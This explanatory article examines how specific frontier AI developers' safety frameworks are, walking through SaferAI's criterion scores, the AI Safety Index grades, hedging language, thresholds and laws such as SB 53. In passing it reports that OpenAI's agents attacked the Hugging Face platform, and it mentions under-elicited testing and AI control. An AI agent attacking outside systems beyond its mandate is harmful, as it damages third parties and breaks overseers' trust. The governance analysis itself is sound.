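# Measuring how specific AI safety documents are: external scorecards and text analysis

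## What makes a safety commitment specific

A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes to explain how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks concentrate on a few large dangers, such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and AI systems that automate AI research. Some of their sentences are promises that an outsider could check against events, while others would be consistent with almost anything the developer did. Since 2024, several groups have tried to measure that difference, either by having people grade what developers publish or by using software to count and extract particular kinds of wording.

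A commitment is a sentence in which a developer says what it will do, rather than what it believes, has done or hopes for. Its specificity is the degree to which an outsider could tell from the text alone whether the developer has kept it.

### The documents and the law around them

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a policy of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that have published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. In *Evaluating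 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the risk-management group SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had agreed to publish a policy but had not done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never agreed to publish one.

Developers also produce two other kinds of document alongside the framework. A system card, or model card, describes how the developer tested one model and what the tests found. A risk report is the developer's periodic account of the danger its models pose, and it can include models that only its own staff use. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change between versions, notes that version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, sets a schedule of one risk report every three to six months. Cards and risk reports mostly describe what has already happened, so outsiders look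 in them for evidence that a developer kept a promise. The promise itself is usually in the framework.

Frameworks began as voluntary documents and are now partly compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. In the EU, a developer can show that it meets its duties under the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework with "measurable" risk tiers. If a developer revises its framework, the Code gives it five business days to send the AI Office an update, while California gives it thirty days to publish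 any materially changed framework with a justification.

More rules are coming. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field. In November 2026, a panel convened by California's governor recommended state safety standards and licensed auditors, which are still only proposals to the legislature, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). For now, SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to thresholds but lets it choose them, so the developer's wording largely determines what it can later violate.

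### The parts of a commitment

Zhu treats a sentence as a commitment when the developer is its grammatical subject and the verb ties the developer to some practice, however weakly. Descriptions of risk, definitions, other people's duties and past test results do not count. Zhu ranks the verbs by strength. The strongest are "must", "will", "commit to" and a plain present tense ("we test every model"). Next are "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", followed by "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". A hedging term is a word or phrase that weakens a commitment, such as one of the lower-ranked verbs or a qualifier like "as appropriate".

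The verb is only one part, though. A reader who wanted to hold a developer to its word would also need to know who acts, what they do, what sets the duty off, at what level, by when, and who checks. Here is one invented promise about biological misuse, first in a vague version:

*As our models grow more capable, we aim to put appropriate safeguards in place where testing points to a serious risk of biological misuse.*

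And in a specific one:

*If a model scores 60 percent or more on our published virology test, the chief safety officer will, within 14 days, block outside access to it until an independent laboratory has made 1,000 attempts to get past its safeguards, succeeded in fewer than 5, and published the result.*

| Element | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "we" | the chief safety officer |
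| How firmly | "aim to" | "will" |
| What is done | "put appropriate safeguards in place" | block outside access |
| Trigger | "where testing points to" a risk | a result on the published virology test |
| Threshold | "serious" | 60 percent to block; fewer than 5 successes in 1,000 to unblock |
| By when | "as our models grow more capable" | within 14 days |
| Who checks | nobody named | an independent laboratory, which publishes its result |

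The specific version makes it easier to tell whether the developer has broken its word. The developer would have done so if the model scored 70 percent and was still on sale a month later with no laboratory report. It is hard to think of evidence that would show the developer had broken the vague version, because even if it added no safeguards at all, it could reply that the risk had not looked serious or that its existing safeguards were appropriate.

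The specific version is a conditional commitment, a promise of the form "if this is observed, we will do that", with a number in both the condition and the response. The virology score is a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of how dangerous the model is. The laboratory's success rate is a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues want developers to publish such pairs and explain why they think the control is good enough for the risk.

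The sentence still has gaps. It doesn't define "attempt", and the laboratory checks the safeguards but not whether the officer met the deadline. A developer could also keep the score under 60 percent by testing the model half-heartedly, so it matters whether the developer promises to draw out the model's full abilities during testing. METR finds such a promise in seven of the twelve frameworks. Specificity is a matter of degree, but one vague part can make a sentence useless even when the other six are specific.

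Real frameworks rarely have all the parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk managers in aviation or nuclear power. When developers revise a framework, they often change one part and leave the rest. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", which makes it less clear who acts. In the same revision, a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) that "will be updated" became one that "may be updated if deemed necessary", which makes the commitment less firm. Zhu considered scoring only the verbs but rejected the idea because most of the material changes in the frameworks were to other parts, such as scope, actor and consequence.

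### Vagueness, ambiguity, discretion and silence

People tend to call any weak promise vague. Four different faults hide under that word, and each needs a different repair.

A vague term has no clear boundary. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which METR reproduces, describes a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. The baseline is clear enough, but "meaningful" is vague. Some amounts of help clearly qualify and others clearly don't, and honest readers could disagree indefinitely about the amounts in between. A number or a worked example would leave less room for disagreement.

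An ambiguous sentence has two readings, each of which may be specific. "We will test every model before deployment" could mean before the public gets the model or before the developer's own staff start using it. The writer has to say which is meant, because adding a number would not resolve the ambiguity.

A commitment can also leave the company discretion, so the reader may know exactly what the action is but not whether it will happen. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. Stelling and colleagues found that by August the wording was "we may notify". They also quote a rule from OpenAI that leaves leadership free to decide either way without using a hedging term: "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions", including the decision to accept whatever risk remains.

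A framework can also lack specificity because it leaves a subject out. METR found conditions for halting the development of a model in eight of the twelve frameworks, and none in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Other omissions are harder to spot. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five frameworks with international risk-management standards and found that developers often don't explain why they chose a threshold or how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. Most also don't say clearly whether the people in charge will have the resources to do the job. Omissions are a problem for methods that count words, since a framework that skips a subject contains no hedging terms about it and may look firmer as a result.

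The faults also combine. "We may take appropriate measures" is vague about the measures and leaves the developer free to take none.

### Specific does not mean strict, or true

A threshold can be precise but badly chosen. In its December 2025 framework, xAI set a criterion for deploying a model: a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. Anyone who could run the test could check whether a model met the criterion, but a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with general language about acceptable risk with a margin of security, a change that Zhu codes as a weakening. Outsiders can no longer tell whether the company's real standard has gone up or down, so the framework is less specific than before, even though the old threshold was a poor one.

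The reverse is just as common in ordinary speech. "We will never release a dangerous model" sounds stricter than any percentage but commits the developer to very little until someone defines "dangerous". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, under their scoring, a developer can earn a good mark for defining its thresholds and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

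A developer can break a precisely worded promise. According to the same study, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Reading a document alone can't show whether the developer does what it says. A developer with careful internal practice may also publish a thin framework and score badly. But a specific promise makes a lapse visible. Outsiders could see that a document was missing for Grok 4 because xAI had said it would publish one.

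### Why developers write loosely

Some of the looseness surely reflects real uncertainty, because there is no settled method for turning a test score into a probability of catastrophe. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by pointing to a "nascent and evolving understanding" of how to assess frontier risk. Developers also want room to adapt, since a threshold that suited the models of 2024 may suit those of 2026 badly. A developer that binds itself to a fixed threshold can also fall behind competitors that do not, so some frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer judge its risk relative to what competitors already do. Finally, specific promises create legal exposure. Under SB 53 a developer can be fined for breaking its own promises, so one that promises less has less to violate. Older laws create exposure too. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for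 Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, alleges under unfair-competition and nuisance law that OpenAI misled the public, citing its assurances of strict control and constant oversight. The allegations are untested, and in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) a company spokesperson replies that the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. All four motives can produce the same wording, which makes it hard to infer a motive from the text.

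### Two ways of measuring, and two tests for each

In human grading, people score a developer's documents or conduct against a list of criteria. Examples include SaferAI's 65 criteria for frameworks, the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch. In text analysis, a program (sometimes a language model) counts hedging terms in the documents or extracts conditional commitments and quantified thresholds. A quantified threshold is a trigger or standard stated as a number with a unit and a way of measuring it. Any such tool must be reliable and valid.

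Reliability is whether two graders, or two runs of a tool, give the same text the same score. Simple percentages of agreement can flatter a tool, so researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for luck:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zhu's results show why correcting for chance matters. Zhu had fresh copies of a language model re-code 249 disputed items, and they agreed with the study's codes on whether a change was material 93 percent of the time. Alpha was only 0.43, because nearly all the items were material changes and a coder who always answered "material" would have agreed about as often. On a harder question, whether the developer's own account had announced a change, two other models reached 0.59 and 0.60 against the study's codes, below Krippendorff's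 minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. All these coders were language models using the same codebook, and no human coded independently of Zhu, so even the high values elsewhere in the study show consistency more than correctness.

A score is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. A program that counts the word "may" is perfectly reliable, because it returns the same total on every run, but its count is not always a valid measure of weakened promises. It counts the "may" in a sentence saying that an attacker may use a model to find software flaws, where the word describes a danger and doesn't weaken a promise. It also misses OpenAI's rule about leadership's final decisions, which weakens a promise without using the word. A person would classify both sentences correctly, but human graders are less reliable. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable graders could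 disagree over whether a developer has "partially" or "moderately" addressed a criterion, a difference of 25 percentage points on their scale.

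## SaferAI's ratings: 65 criteria applied to the text of frameworks

The scorecard that stays closest to the wording of frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France. It aims to make advanced AI safer and to hold private developers to account, according to the statement of purpose reposted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* For their study of twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues marked each developer from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. Beside each of the 780 marks, they printed any relevant quotations, their reasoning and, for most, a way to improve.

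### How a framework becomes a percentage

The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, and several colleagues, who adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues broke that proposal into checklists. They call the result an aspirational benchmark and think low marks may be natural for such a young field.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

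- **Risk identification** (9 criteria) covers which dangers the developer tracks, how it looks for unfamiliar ones, and whether it has worked out step by step how they could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** (15 criteria) covers how much risk the developer will accept and which measurements would tell it that it is near the limit.
- **Risk treatment** (21 criteria) covers the safeguards, the evidence that they work, and continued testing.
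- **Risk governance** (20 criteria) covers who decides, who can object, who audits, and what the public gets to know.

The quarters carry equal weight but contain unequal numbers of criteria, so the average criterion in risk identification affects the total more than twice as much as the average one in risk treatment. The weights of individual criteria vary far more. Covering the main risks described in the research literature is worth 5 points out of 100, while promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference is worth about 0.2.

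For each criterion, a grader looks for relevant passages in the framework, compares them with the checklist and picks one of seven levels:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with some structure but important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive, with attention to unusual cases |
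| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the graders thought it took more precision to distinguish no mention from a passing mention than to separate two middling answers. The full definitions also refer to how thorough the developer's implementation appears. Graders see only the text, so this presumably means the implementation the text describes.

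Discretionary language lowers a mark, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". There is no fixed deduction, though, so the overall mark doesn't show how much was taken off for hedging. OpenAI and xAI both got 50% on the criterion about halting development when safeguards fall short, even though OpenAI's commitment was firmer. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its critical threshold, but lost marks because it said nothing about withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", wording that Stelling and colleagues themselves call heavily hedged.

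The method also lets third-party verification substitute for detail when scoring security measures and safeguards against misuse. In each case, if a developer's process for having third parties verify the measures earns a higher mark than its own description and evidence of them, only the third-party mark counts. The rule did not change any developer's score in this study, because none got more than 25% for third-party verification, and those that got 25% had scored higher for their own description and evidence.

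One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between developers, and the group discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. In describing this process, Stelling and colleagues report no agreement statistic, such as percentage agreement or Krippendorff's alpha. Their procedure wouldn't have produced a meaningful one, since the reviewers could see the existing scores. Measuring the ratings' reliability would require a second team to score a sample of the frameworks without seeing the first team's scores.

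Small disagreements over scores can change the ranking. Anthropic finished one point ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI got 50% for explaining why it leaves some risks out of its framework. A score one level higher on that criterion would have added 1.25 points to its total, roughly enough to erase Anthropic's lead.

### One criterion from quotation to total

Criterion 2.2.1.2 bears most directly on quantified thresholds. SaferAI uses it to assess whether the developer has set a numerical threshold on at least one key risk indicator (KRI) for every kind of risk the developer covers.

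Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, included such a number for AI systems that speed up AI research. The threshold was based on effective training compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for more efficient methods. A model would cross it by causing the effective compute of the world's leading systems to grow as much in one year as it had in an average two years between 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year.

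The graders called this quite precise but complained that Anthropic hadn't said how it would measure the acceleration. They also found no numbers in its other thresholds. The threshold for weapons of mass destruction, for instance, described a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain them. The graders gave Anthropic 25%.

That mark then passes through four layers of weights:

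| Layer | Weight in the next layer | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative KRI thresholds | 45% | 25% |
| Key risk indicators | 30% | 33% |
| Putting the risk tolerance into practice | 65% | 29% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | 21% |
| Overall | | 34% |

Multiplying the weights gives the criterion's share of the total:

0.45 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.022

So the criterion is worth about 2.2 points out of 100, and Anthropic collected a quarter of them, or 0.55. If it had published a measurable number for every risk and earned full marks, its total would have risen by about 1.6 points. The last step is a plain average of the four dimensions:

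(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, or about 34%

Amazon also got 25% on this criterion, without naming a figure. Its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks refer to "material uplift", meaning that the model makes an attacker appreciably more capable than existing tools would. Amazon said it could measure uplift in controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't, but it didn't say how much would count as material. Under the checklist, an indicator earns credit if someone could measure it, even if the developer hasn't chosen a cut-off. Anthropic had given a number but no measurement, so equal marks for the two companies are defensible. The 25% on "quantitative thresholds" doesn't mean that a quarter of either company's thresholds had numbers.

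Numbers also matter little to the overall score. Five of the 65 criteria explicitly require quantities: two on risk tolerance, one on risk indicators and two on controls. Together they are worth about 8.6 points out of 100, based on the weights in the appendix. The highest score on them was OpenAI's 0.87 points. In principle, a framework with no numerical thresholds could score above 90% overall. The overall score is best read as a measure of how much of standard risk management a framework covers, with specificity as one part of that. The individual criteria are a better guide to specificity.

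The published scores also contain some inconsistencies. The appendix gives NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere 15% for key risk indicators, although none of them scored above 10% on any of the three component criteria, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest component. The discrepancy amounts to about half a point of Naver's overall score. The appendix also describes Meta's thresholds as "more clearly quantitatively defined" than those of its peers, but gives Meta 0% on the criterion that measures this. These errors are too small to change the general picture, but they affect the part of the scorecard most relevant to specificity.

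### Risk indicators and controls

The paired risk and control indicators that Stelling and colleagues look for are based on a risk tolerance, which is the most risk the developer is willing to accept. Their example is less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. The developer can't measure that probability directly, so it sets a threshold on a key risk indicator (KRI) instead, such as a score on a test of hacking ability. If a model crosses that threshold, the developer's safeguards have to meet a matching threshold on a key control indicator (KCI), and the developer should stop if they can't.

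A KCI threshold is a standard that the safeguards have to reach together, not a list of the safeguards. OpenAI, for example, described its security measures for models at its High level in detail and got 50% for defining them. It got only 10% for specifying the level of protection those measures had to achieve, because it declined to state what would be enough.

KCIs come in three kinds. Containment indicators concern theft of the model, and deployment indicators concern misuse by people with access to it. Assurance indicators concern the model itself, in particular whether there is good evidence that a capable model won't cause harm on its own initiative. Eight of the twelve developers had nothing on assurance and scored 0%.

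For the rest, the best marks in the industry fall sharply when the criterion changes from words to numbers:

| Subject | Best mark for a description in words | Best mark for a number |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 75% (Meta) | 10% (OpenAI, Meta, Magic) |
| KRI thresholds | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Magic) |
| Containment KCIs | 90% (G42) | 50% (Google DeepMind) |
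| Deployment KCIs | 75% (OpenAI) | 10% (Anthropic, OpenAI) |

Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for quantitative KRI thresholds. No developer scored above 10% for quantitative deployment KCIs, and Anthropic earned its 10% for saying, without giving a figure, that its defences "might entail achieving a high overall recall rate" in catching misuse. Google DeepMind scored highest on containment because it tied its thresholds to security levels published by the research organisation RAND, which describe what kind of attacker a developer can keep out. Using an existing scale looks like the easiest way to become more specific, but only Google DeepMind got substantial credit for it.

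All twelve scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but never said what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI named a smaller figure, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and also left out the probability. The scores are hard to reconcile. On the criterion for stating probabilities, OpenAI got 10% for its definition and xAI got 0%, while Meta got 10% for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risk.

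The link between risk and control is also weak. No developer got more than 50% for explaining why its safeguard standards would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic got 10%, partly because of a marginal-risk clause. Under the clause, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. A competitor's conduct could therefore change Anthropic's commitments without any change to its models or its text. The checklist rules this out because the adequacy of a safeguard is supposed to depend on the developer's own risk tolerance, not on what other companies accept.

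Developers can be exact when the subject is familiar. Naver promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and got 90% for evaluation frequency. Anthropic gave a time interval and a trigger based on computing power, and got 100%. Amazon described security measures over nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses. Scheduling and encryption were well understood long before frontier AI, so being specific about them commits a company to something it already knows how to do.

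### The scores and the peer ceiling

The overall scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%:

| Developer | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
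| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic and OpenAI score well above the rest. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped write, comes third. No developer reaches 50% in any dimension.

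The last row gives the peer ceiling, which addresses the objection that the criteria demand things no AI company could do. Stelling and colleagues calculated it by taking the highest mark any developer had earned on each criterion and combining those marks using the usual weights. A developer that adopted the best published text on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, without inventing anything. Sixteen of the 65 top marks belong to companies outside the group that the study counts as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), so the leaders could also borrow from other companies.

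The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, at 55 points, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 22. The graders explain that risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors have existed in banking and aviation for decades, so a developer that lacks them has chosen not to adopt them. That seems right for a 0% on having a management risk committee. All twelve developers also received 0% for a fully quantified risk tolerance, but that may be because nobody yet knows how to attach a defensible probability to an AI catastrophe.

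A developer that copied every best practice would still earn only about 1.3 of the 8.6 points available on the five criteria that require quantities, because existing frameworks contain no good text to copy for most of those points.

The 54% ceiling also doesn't prove what a developer could carry out in practice. Stelling and colleagues note that a practice that works at one company may not transfer to another, and that companies away from the frontier may face less pressure to implement what they publish. A firm whose models are nowhere near a dangerous threshold gives up little by promising to stop there. The ceiling shows that at least one company has been willing to publish each provision, but no company has published all of them.

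### From the first ratings to the paper

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, used a different method, scoring six companies on a five-point scale for how they searched their models for flaws, modelled threats and reduced risk. The graders gave credit for anything public, including system cards and research papers. According to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, xAI came last with 0 out of 5. Meta and Mistral AI also fell into the "very weak" category, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", and Anthropic came first.

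By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to rating only frameworks, scoring them on 65 criteria from 0% to 100%. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes this scale. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower than it had the year before, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind.

Stelling and colleagues defend the narrower scope because a framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, while a model card or a paper may record something the company did only once. They also thought it fairer to small companies, which publish less, and more consistent, since model cards vary in depth even within one company. This is the better design for measuring commitments, but it made the new scores hard to compare with the earlier ones. For example, Anthropic described an open-ended search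 for unknown risks in a 2022 research paper, which graders could take into account when they read everything. Graders who read only the framework found no such commitment there and gave Anthropic 0% for it, although the company had done nothing new.

So a fall between October 2024 and July 2025 doesn't by itself mean that a developer weakened its promises, though some did. The study lists changes for which Anthropic lost marks compared with the first version of its policy. One week before releasing a model that required its third tier of security, Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider that this tier had to withstand. It also dropped a more detailed procedure for escalating problems, which had included a numerical safety margin. OpenAI lost marks for removing safety drills and a process for finding unknown categories of risk, and for adding a marginal-risk clause. No one can say how many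 points of the fall came from such changes and how many from the new method, because the published ratings don't include a full re-marking of the 2024 frameworks under the 2025 rules.

The July 2025 ratings and those in the paper, which first appeared that December, are easier to compare because they use the same criteria and scale. Anthropic and Meta each lost one point, xAI lost two, and the scores for OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not change. Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way, so the lost points for Anthropic and Meta most likely come from re-marking or rounding. xAI's loss is consistent with the weaker wording of its August revision. Google DeepMind also lost marks because of its revision, although its total stayed the same. A change of one or two points is therefore about as large as the noise in the method.

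Stelling and colleagues have since revised the paper, and it now discusses version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026. Anthropic's score of 34% is still for version 2.2, which version 3 replaced. The graders also left out a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, because they considered the older policy more comprehensive. Version 3 removed the promise to pause unilaterally, and the criterion on pausing is worth 3.25 points, more than quantitative risk indicators are.

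### What the marks leave out

The first limit Stelling and colleagues acknowledge is that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A developer can promise an outside audit, earn a high mark, and then hire an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to find problems. Graders would need internal documents and evidence of how the safeguards perform to catch this. For some criteria, the checklists cover how the developer will choose its experts and guarantee their independence. This helps a little, but a company can still describe a good selection process and choose badly.

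The second limit is that the ratings assess the text of frameworks, not whether developers follow it, as Grok 4's missing model card showed. The ratings may even widen the gap between text and practice, since a public score gives developers a reason to write promises for the sake of their reputation.

They reply that they chose criteria for practices that developers ought to document publicly. They regard any legal liability that detailed promises create for a company as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. In their view, a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

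The reply works for specificity. Outsiders can't hold a company to a procedure they have never seen, so an undocumented practice looks the same to them as a missing one. The reply works less well as a verdict on safety. Some security details are more useful to an attacker than to the public, and a developer may reasonably withhold them. The graders also accept that a framework can serve as an internal tool for working out what good risk management would look like, and that loose wording may suit that purpose. They conclude that current frameworks fit this role better than they fit external accountability. A developer that never meant its framework to be a contract could accept nearly every mark in the study and object only that the marks measure something it never set out to do. That objection has become harder to make in California since SB 53 took effect.

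## The AI Safety Index: grades from an expert panel

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the fourth edition, from July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on topics ranging from benchmark results to the treatment of whistleblowers. These experts decide for themselves what matters most, whereas SaferAI fixes the weight of every criterion before grading starts. Safety frameworks are only one of the six domains graded, so a company's overall grade is a weak indication of how specific its promises are.

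### From evidence to letter

The institute's staff begin by collecting evidence on 37 indicators:

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests the company has run on its main models, and who checked them |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published framework |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
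| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, and the company's stance on regulation |

Most of the evidence is public and comes from system cards, research papers, policies, interviews and news reports. In April 2026 staff also sent the companies a 35-question survey about things that rarely become public, such as whistleblowing rules and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets with a column for each company and gave them to the panel on 3 June 2026, the cut-off date for evidence.

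The panel consisted of six academics and the head of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains closest to their expertise, with optional comments. The sheets describe what each letter means but set no weights for the factors within a domain, so in Safety Frameworks one reviewer might care mostly about thresholds and another about who has the power to stop a release.

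Staff convert the letters into numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. Two averages follow:

domain score = average of the reviewers' grades in that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

Suppose five reviewers give a framework B, B, B-, C+ and C. The domain score is:

(3.0 + 3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 5 = 2.6

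That is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the institute would probably print it as a C+, because it appears to award a letter only when a score reaches that letter's value. All 17 overall grades in its tables for December 2025 and July 2026 fit this rule. If the company then made its framework vaguer and one of the reviewers who gave a B switched to a C, the domain score would fall to 2.4, which is still a C+, and the overall score would fall by 0.03.

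Rounding can also turn a tiny change in score into a change of grade. OpenAI's overall score was 2.31 in December 2025 and 2.28 in July 2026. A C+ starts at 2.3, so its grade dropped to a C, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) marked the drop with a downward arrow. If five people graded a domain, one reviewer marking OpenAI a letter lower there could have caused the whole fall. The report's text still gives OpenAI a C+, and its web page describes a scale of whole letters, without pluses or minuses.

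### The domain that covers frameworks

The four indicators in Safety Frameworks are SaferAI's four dimensions. The institute also borrows some of the evidence behind them, but its reviewers do their own grading. They work in less detail than SaferAI, which marks 65 criteria, while the institute's staff summarise each framework under 13 headings, such as "setting a risk tolerance" and "audit".

The summaries matter because they classify frameworks by specificity before any reviewer gives a grade. Under the heading on turning risk tolerance into thresholds, staff describe Google DeepMind's thresholds as qualitative throughout and OpenAI's as mostly qualitative, with a more quantitative baseline for AI that speeds up AI research. Reviewers with time to read the frameworks, which the sheets link to, could check these labels, but those who relied on the sheets would accept any mistakes in them.

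The label "quantitative thresholds" is too generous for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document the company wrote for legal purposes. Staff apply it because the framework describes large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths from one incident or $1 billion in damage, the same figures California's SB 53 uses to define catastrophic risk. These figures describe the size of disaster Anthropic wants to prevent, but they don't set a test result at which it has to act.

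The sheet on xAI summarises the company's August 2025 framework, although xAI had issued a new version in December, well before the cut-off. Reviewers may therefore have graded an outdated document.

The descriptions of the letters leave room for specificity without making it decisive:

| Grade | Framework |
|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive on risks, thresholds, safeguards and governance, with strong accountability |
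| B | Robust, with defined thresholds and oversight, and minor gaps in scope or clarity |
| C | Basic, without clear thresholds or without detail on governance |
| D | Weak, with vague treatment of risks and safeguards |
| F | No credible framework |

A "defined" threshold doesn't have to be a number, so a framework with no quantified thresholds could earn a B if reviewers found its verbal definitions clear enough. The sheets also include the relevant passages of the EU Code of Practice and of state laws beside the companies' summaries, but the institute tells reviewers to treat these as context, not as grading criteria.

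The grades also depend on more than the framework's text. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have published no framework, which should mean an F, yet both got a D-. They had signed a set of safety commitments from a Chinese state research institute, which one reviewer dismissed as generic, but DeepSeek had signed them too and got an F. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai did better because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. That may be a fair view of the companies, but an outsider can't learn what either company has promised from the fact that it has a safety team.

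### What a vaguer framework costs

Because Safety Frameworks is one domain out of six, a change of a full letter there moves the overall score by:

1.0 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.17

A single step in the domain grade, such as from B to B-, moves the overall score by 0.05 to 0.07. Thresholds alone have a smaller effect. A reviewer who weighted the four indicators equally would count risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds, as a quarter of the domain, or about 4 percent of the overall score. If every reviewer did this and a company's thresholds fell from B to D quality, its overall score would drop by 0.08, compared with Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI.

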